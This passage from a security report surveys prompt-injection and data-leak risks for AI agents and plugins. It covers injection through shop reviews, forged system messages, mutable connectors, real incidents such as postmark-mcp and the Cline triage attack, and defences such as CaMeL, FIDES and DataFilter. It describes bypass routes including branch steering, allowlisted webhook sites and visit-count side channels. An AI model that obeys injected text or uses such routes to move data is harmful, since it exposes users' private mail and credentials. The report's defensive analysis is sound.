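Private data can reach the model by accident. For example, if a server fails to connect to a database, a careless error message may include the secret key it used, and the model can then repeat the key in an answer or in another tool call. Nothing in the server's code sends the key to an outsider, so a conventional scanner can miss the problem. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, traced such paths through the code of 10,655 servers and found that 1,317 of them (12.4%) had at least one. Some of these paths lead only to a log file on the user's own computer, which an outsider could not read without breaking in.

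Tools that change something outside the assistant also account for a growing share of tool use. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 public MCP tools, which found that this share rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Not all of these tools can send data to a stranger, since editing a local file also counts as a change.

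An attacker who can contact a server directly doesn't need to trick a model. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched the open internet for MCP servers in July 2026, confirmed 640 and tested 414 by sending them requests. The tests found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, including SQL injection, which parameterised queries are designed to prevent. Of the tested servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth. This is not a problem for a server with only public data, but the confirmed servers offered 687 tools that could run commands on the host machine without any access control.

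The servers Padilla measured also appeared and disappeared quickly. Of 464 online in one round of measurements, 41.6% had disappeared three days later, so a list of safe servers would soon be out of date.

Automated scans raise many false alarms, and the largest survey measured how many. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry and searched it for 31 suspicious patterns. The scan flagged 11.1% of the servers for a serious weakness. Kraishan then checked 294 flagged items by hand and judged only 56% of them to be real. The correction for each type of weakness is

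corrected share = share of servers flagged × share of checked flags that were real

The most common serious weakness was a server open to the network without authentication. It was flagged at a rate of 9.57%, and 71% of those flags were real, so the corrected rate is about 6.8%. For flaws that would let an attacker run commands, only 17% of the flags were real. Correcting for false flags lowers the overall rate of serious weaknesses from 11.1% to roughly 7.6%. One person did all the checking, so the correction is approximate.

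A code scan also misses servers whose code is private. Zhang and colleagues counted 18,770 active servers in the same registry. Of these, 3,007 offered only a remote connection, so users had no code to inspect and had to rely on the description.

### Chatbots on shopping sites

Small businesses often use ready-made software to add a chatbot to their website, and some of these chatbots read text written by strangers. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 such products, found on 10,417 websites. Fifteen of the products could learn about a shop by reading its web pages, but they did not distinguish the shop's own product descriptions from customers' reviews. Anyone who can post a review can therefore give the chatbot text to read.

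The researchers sampled 100 e-commerce sites that all used the same product, and about 13% had already exposed their chatbot to this kind of content. The true share for that product could be anywhere from about 8% to 21% (95% confidence interval), and other products may differ.

Whether the attack works depends largely on how the software labels the review. In the researchers' own set-up, injected text got the chatbot to do unauthorised tasks in 25% to 100% of cases when the software broke the separation between roles, and in 0% to 25% when it kept them apart. Eight of the products also let a visitor forge earlier messages in the conversation, including ones that appeared to come from the system. The makers of the most widely used product fixed the critical problems after the researchers reported them.

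For now, the harm is often limited to a stranger getting a shop's chatbot to write computer code. The harm grows as shops connect their chatbots to tools that can hold customers' data, such as order lookup.

### Plugins that change after approval

A user approves a plugin once, but the developer can go on changing it. In July 2026 the Russian news site SecurityLab ran a headline saying that a third of Claude and ChatGPT connectors had changed their permissions in six weeks (Antipov, 2026, *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?*). The original is PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes*, and it reports something broader. The firm tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June, and 931 of them, or 37%, changed in some way. Permissions were a small part of it:

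| Change | Count |
|---|---|
| New tools on existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Tool descriptions rewritten | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed what inputs they accept | 664 |
| Connectors that began adding general instructions to the context | 283 |
| New permission scopes requested | 86 |
| Connectors that changed the address they communicate with | 50 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools able to create, edit or delete | 21 |

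The 86 new scopes came from a few connectors. In PromptArmor's examples, Slack went from 1 scope to 34, Brex added 16 and Dropbox went from none to 8. If the total includes these, three connectors account for 57 of the 86 new scopes, and at most 32 of the 2,517 connectors (about 1.3%, not a third) asked for wider permissions.

The other changes still matter. A request for wider scopes should send the user back to the sign-in page, but a connector can add a tool within its existing scopes without a new sign-in. During the study, Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24, and the number that can write data rose from 3 to 10. A read-only connector that adds a sending tool gives the whole assistant a new way to send data out.

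Most of these changes are probably improvements that users wanted, and PromptArmor sells a service that monitors them. Harmful changes can be hard to distinguish from useful ones. In one of PromptArmor's examples, a connector called Aleph began instructing the model to send feedback whenever one of its tools gave a poor result. Developers have good reason to want such reports, but the feedback may contain whatever the user was working on. Hu and colleagues' malicious logging tool was outwardly similar.

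Data can also go further than the user expects. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reviewed the tools of all 487 connectors in Claude's directory and judged that 189 connectors probably pass some requests to a second AI service. If a user approves Zoom's connector and asks it about past meetings, for instance, Zoom may send the question to one of the AI companies it uses, which the user may never have heard of.

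Listings in the official MCP registry also change. Among 8,900 servers with more than one published version, Kraishan found that 51.1% had changed what they advertise and 40.6% had done so silently, for instance by rewriting a description under the same name. The silent changers included 370 servers (4.2%) that had kept their name but moved to a different host. The registry record would look the same whether a developer had switched to a cheaper hosting company or a criminal had taken over the name. The registry also doesn't store tool descriptions, so it can't show changes to them, which would be the most useful changes for an attacker.

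OpenAI had a stricter rule on paper in 2023, when it said that it would remove plugins that changed, according to Iqbal and colleagues.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

At least one plugin became malicious after an update. In September 2025 the security firm Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, a third-party package that let assistants send email through a service called Postmark. The first 15 versions worked as advertised, but then a new version added the package's author as a hidden recipient of every message. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week, but downloads are a poor guide to the number of victims, and Koi's figure of around 300 organisations was a guess.

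This attack stole real mail through an MCP server, but it was ordinary malware, not prompt injection. The model called the right tool with the right recipient, and the package's code then added the other address. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would have leaked just as much mail. As with other malware, the defence is to check code before installing or updating it.

Users can extend OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on their own computers, with skills from a public store called ClawHub. In February 2026 Koi Security reported 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 it had examined. Most came with directions for installing another program that they supposedly needed, and that program stole passwords. If the user follows the directions, this is the old trick of persuading someone to install malware. If the assistant follows them by itself, it is closer to prompt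 injection by a dishonest plugin. The count of malicious skills does not measure how often either happened.

The largest of these thefts relied on stolen credentials and did not involve tricking a model. Drift, a chatbot owned by the company Salesloft, talks to visitors on business websites and connects to the businesses' customer records in Salesforce. In August 2025 Google's threat intelligence group reported that intruders had stolen Drift's OAuth tokens and used them to copy data from Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and access keys. Each customer had given Drift standing access through a token that worked for whoever held it, so one break-in at the supplier may have affected more than 700 organisations.

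Prompt injection seems to have contributed to an attack on Cline, a coding assistant, in February 2026. Cline's developers used a language model to sort bug reports. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could put instructions to that model in a report's title and, after several more steps, obtain the credentials for publishing Cline's software. About a week later, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline that installed OpenClaw on users' machines. The stolen credentials belonged to the developers, and the attack did not go through a user's mailbox or files.

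In April 2026 Google described a search for injected instructions in a public archive of web pages. Many of the instructions it found were jokes, attempts to promote a business in AI summaries, or requests that AI systems stay away. A few were crude attempts to steal data. Malicious examples increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The search did not cover emails, calendar invitations or support tickets, which carried the instructions in several of the most serious demonstrations.

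These cases suggest that criminals have so far had easier ways to steal through plugins than prompt injection. They are weaker evidence that thefts by injection are rare, because other thefts leave more traces. Koi could read the changed line in postmark-mcp's code, and stolen Drift tokens produced bulk requests in Salesforce's logs. An attack like ShadowLeak gives the victim little to notice or report. The assistant's vendor may have a record of the tool calls, but it would have to recognise one odd web address among many ordinary ones.

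## Tests of safeguards placed outside the model

Designers of safeguards outside the model assume that an attacker will sometimes mislead it. Ordinary code, such as Bhattarai and Vu's policy engine, applies written rules about which tools may run and where data may go. But someone has to write the rules, and the assistant can no longer do everything it could before.

### Two models instead of one

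*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, April 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never receives untrusted content. The quarantined model reads the untrusted content but has no tools. Software passes results between them under placeholder names, so the privileged model can have an email summary displayed without receiving its text.

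This keeps untrusted content away from the part of the assistant that can act, but the quarantined model's output can still end up in a tool call. Willison (2025) relays an example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model looks up the address, but if an attacker has tampered with the notes, it may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document there without seeing the change.

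### CaMeL, step by step

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL in 2025 to fix this flaw. The privileged model, or planner, writes a complete program before the assistant reads anything. For the request about Maria's hotel, the program might look like this:

```
email   = search_mail(sender="Maria", topic="conference")
address = ask_quarantined("Find the hotel's web address", email)
page    = fetch_page(address)
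answer  = ask_quarantined("Is there a room on Thursday?", page)
show_user(answer)
```

An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Any value computed from a labeled value inherits its labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy and allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. CaMeL calls the labels capabilities, after the idea Hardy recommended for the confused deputy problem.

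Suppose the hotel's page contains an instruction to find a password-reset message and send the link to a stranger. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it can only return text. The program has no second mailbox search, and nothing on the page can add one. The theft fails, although the user may get a false answer about the room.

An attack from Maria's account is harder to stop because the plan includes opening a web address found in her email. If the search returned several messages, the quarantined model could copy something private from one of them into an address on the attacker's site. Stopping this depends on the labels, which record that the address comes from private mail and who is allowed to read that mail. The site's operator is not, so a strict policy would block the request.

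The same policy would block the legitimate request, since the real hotel's address also came from Maria's email. The user could approve the request, or a developer could allow addresses that appear unaltered in a message. Choosing such exceptions would be much of the work of running CaMeL. Its designers acknowledge that users must write and maintain the policies and may tire of answering questions.

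The split has a privacy benefit even when nobody is attacking. The planner needs only the user's request, so a cloud company could run it while a smaller model on the user's device reads the mail.

### How much work CaMeL can still do

CaMeL stops nearly every attack in AgentDojo, but researchers disagree widely about how many ordinary tasks it can complete. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give a figure of 67%. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) repeats earlier results for two models, while *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Kairos* (2026) report new runs:

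| Results | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier results with o4-mini-high | 1 of 963 | 62.5% to 81.4%, depending on the setting |
| Earlier results with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 963 | 1.4% to 53.8%, depending on the setting |
| New run in *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29.9% |
| New runs in *Kairos* | 0.2% and 0.4% | About 40% |

The planner's ability explains part of the spread. On the travel tasks, CaMeL completed 74.3% with o4-mini-high and 1.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The set-up also matters. *Kairos* enforced the security policies, and *SecureClaw* connected CaMeL's code to the benchmark through an adapter. Both papers also present a rival system, so their researchers had little reason to maximize CaMeL's performance. The low attack rates are more convincing because they stayed low in all these set-ups.

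Better planners reduce the drop in task success that CaMeL causes, though the drop still varies between models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested recent models on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. With CaMeL, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 87.5% to 82.1%, and Claude Fable 5's fell from 88.4% to 67.0%.

The design works less well for agents that click through websites, because the planner cannot see the screen and must foresee every cookie notice and failed click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, made this work using plans that averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls in AgentDojo. Their agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without the restriction. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) improved on this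 by merging five candidate plans into one. With up to five attempts at each task, its agent completed 36 of 86 tasks, compared with 22 for the earlier system.

### Labels without a fixed plan

Microsoft's FIDES lets the planner choose one step at a time, as an ordinary assistant does. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label each piece of data with the people who may read it and the people who could have written it. When the assistant combines two pieces, the labels follow these rules:

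readers of the result = readers of the first ∩ readers of the second

writers of the result = writers of the first ∪ writers of the second

Suppose only the user and Maria may read Maria's email, while anyone may read the hotel's page. Only the user and Maria may read a note based on both, and its possible writers are Maria and the hotel. One policy stops the assistant from sending the note to the hotel, because the hotel may not read it. Another policy blocks important actions if untrusted text could have influenced the decision to take them.

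FIDES therefore leaves all three parts of the lethal trifecta in place but keeps them from combining. It hides a tool's result from the planner if reading the result would trigger these restrictions. The planner can still query a quarantined model about the hidden text and limit the reply to a fixed form, such as yes or no. This lets it add a meeting to the calendar if an email requests one. An attacker can make the answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into a one-bit reply.

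In AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o. FIDES reduced this to 21 without enforcing its policies and to none with them. (AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three, but the researchers checked them by hand and excluded them.)

FIDES completed far fewer tasks than the ordinary agent, averaging 50% against 84% across AgentDojo's four settings. When Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, they are comparing it with one working under the same policies. Better models narrow the gap here too. With OpenAI's o1, and with policies switched off for both, FIDES was only 6.3% behind the ordinary agent.

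### Simpler restrictions

Developers who need an assistant for only a few jobs can use simpler designs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) presents six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Two of the patterns are Willison's two-model design and CaMeL's program-based design. The table lists the other four and three proposals from elsewhere: IsolateGPT, Meta's Rule of Two, and the privilege-dropping rule that David C favours.

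| Design | How it works | Part of the trifecta it limits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Untrusted content | The model cannot use what a tool returns |
| Plan then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before reading any results | Outbound routes outside the plan | The model cannot adapt its plan |
| Map-reduce | A model without tools reads each document separately and returns a restricted answer | Untrusted content | Most of the detail is lost |
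| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose | Untrusted content pasted into the prompt | Later steps cannot refer to the prompt |
| IsolateGPT | Each plugin has its own model and memory, and a central hub controls exchanges between plugins | Private data held by other plugins | More model calls and permission requests |
| Rule of Two | Without supervision, an agent may have only two of three things: untrusted input, private access, and the power to change things or communicate | Any one part | A task that needs all three requires supervision |
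| Dropping privileges | After reading someone's text, the model may do only what that person could do | Private data not yet read | Many ordinary tasks must stop after reading a web page |

An attacker can still do limited damage under most of these designs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that collects this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. In the map-reduce design, a separate model reads each file and returns only whether that file is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file wrongly included in the email, but cannot use it to make the assistant fetch other files.

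IsolateGPT would have made Rehberger's 2023 theft harder. The malicious page could have manipulated only the model that served the web reader, and that model would have had to request the user's email from the hub. The user would then have had to notice that a web reader should not need email, as with any design that relies on permission.

The Rule of Two covers more than data theft, because it counts an agent's ability to change things as well as its ability to send data out. But some pairs of abilities that it allows can still be harmful. An agent that reads strangers' text and can delete files, for example, may do serious damage without access to anything private.

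Dropping privileges can also fail to keep mail private. Maria can open any web page, so a model that had just read her email could still open one and put mail already in its context into the address. FIDES covers this case by tracking who may read the data as well as who wrote it.

### A filter that rewrites the input

Developers can add a filter without redesigning the assistant. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a small Llama model to copy incoming text and leave out any injected instructions. The filter receives the user's request as well as the text, which helps it keep harmless instructions such as a to-do list in an email. An early version that did not receive the request stopped every AgentDojo attack, but it did so by deleting anything that resembled an instruction.

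The most effective of four standard AgentDojo attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against GPT-4o alone and 1.2% with the filter. The agent completed 79.4% of its ordinary tasks with the filter, down from 81.4% without it. The filter added about half a second and less than a twentieth of a cent to each task, making it far cheaper than CaMeL or FIDES.

Wang and colleagues also wrote attacks by hand to fool DataFilter, and these succeeded at most 1% of the time. But the adaptive search from *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 100% without a filter. Some of the successful injections looked like a necessary step in the user's task. Like the detectors that the same search defeated, DataFilter adds little enough overhead to be worth using against unsophisticated attacks.

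### Asking the user

Many of these designs ask the user to decide when the rules cannot. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people make these decisions. A research firm hired 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. During each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study but not what it measured. Nothing dangerous ran, even if they approved the command.

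Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped six that it would have allowed.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. They were also reviewing programming commands, which might be harder to recognise as attacks than a request to email a password-reset link to a stranger. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default. But its usage data is consistent with the result. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

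Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with security, but they suggest that people read a plan more carefully than they read repeated requests to run commands. If so, this would favour designs like CaMeL, which could show the user the whole program before running it.

Anthropic also commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection against three Claude models in auto mode. None of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded. This is weak evidence for auto mode itself, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and not against the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran a separate test that was more demanding for the classifier, which missed 12%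 of the planted attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

In one of his *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constant approval requests but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He doubted that any version could catch a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package as part of a routine test.

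### What products use

By late 2026, the main AI companies had put several of these ideas into their products. Since June, ChatGPT has offered Lockdown Mode, which mainly limits the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI states that injected text can still affect ChatGPT's answers in this mode. According to Willison, the limits are fixed rules and do not depend on a model's judgement. He also inferred that ChatGPT's normal settings do not robustly protect data from a determined attacker. OpenAI's security chief recommends the mode for people at higher risk and says it makes ChatGPT less useful.

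Anthropic restricts which addresses Claude's web tool can open, and it has replaced many approval prompts with auto mode. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August, and Anthropic began extending it to most Claude apps in late October. Auto mode's classifier is supposed to block any attempt to send secrets outside, even if it would allow other risky actions.

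A sandbox gives firmer protection than a classifier because its limits do not depend on recognising an attack. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "high-maintenance", since someone has to configure each new capability. None of these product controls separates planning from reading as fully as CaMeL does.

### Where the rules run out

All label-based systems depend on correct labels. In the FIDES tests, the researchers marked a type of data as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so they knew in advance where the attacks would come from. A real developer would not. The zero in their results shows that the enforcement works when the labels are correct, but not how often they would be correct in a real mailbox, where an email from a friend's stolen account looks trustworthy.

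Labels can also get lost when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no extra security policies. A user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database ended up in the summary, which the coordinating agent included in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

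The repair sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, standard attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the repair.

Some tasks cannot be planned in advance because the right next step depends on what a document contains. Costa and colleagues classify 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks this way, but 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the agent must read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of these by design, since it cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one. The user must then approve the action or do the task manually.

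Even a fixed plan can go wrong if the content it uses is false. If the user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss, text in a calendar entry can change the email's contents but not its recipient. Foerster and colleagues call a related attack branch steering. A plan for browsing the web usually includes a step for closing cookie notices, so an attacker can make an advertisement look like one. The agent clicks on it and lands on the attacker's site while still following its plan.

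Finally, data can leave by a route that the rules allow. The browser in Antigravity, Google's programming tool, could open only listed sites, but Willison reported in November 2025 that the default list included webhook.site, where anyone can record the requests they receive. That list was easy to correct, but it is harder to stop an assistant from revealing a secret through its pattern of actions. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that takes a secret number and requests a page that many times. No request contains the number, but the site's owner can count the visits. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such leaks because that would mean forbidding almost any visible action once the assistant had read something private.
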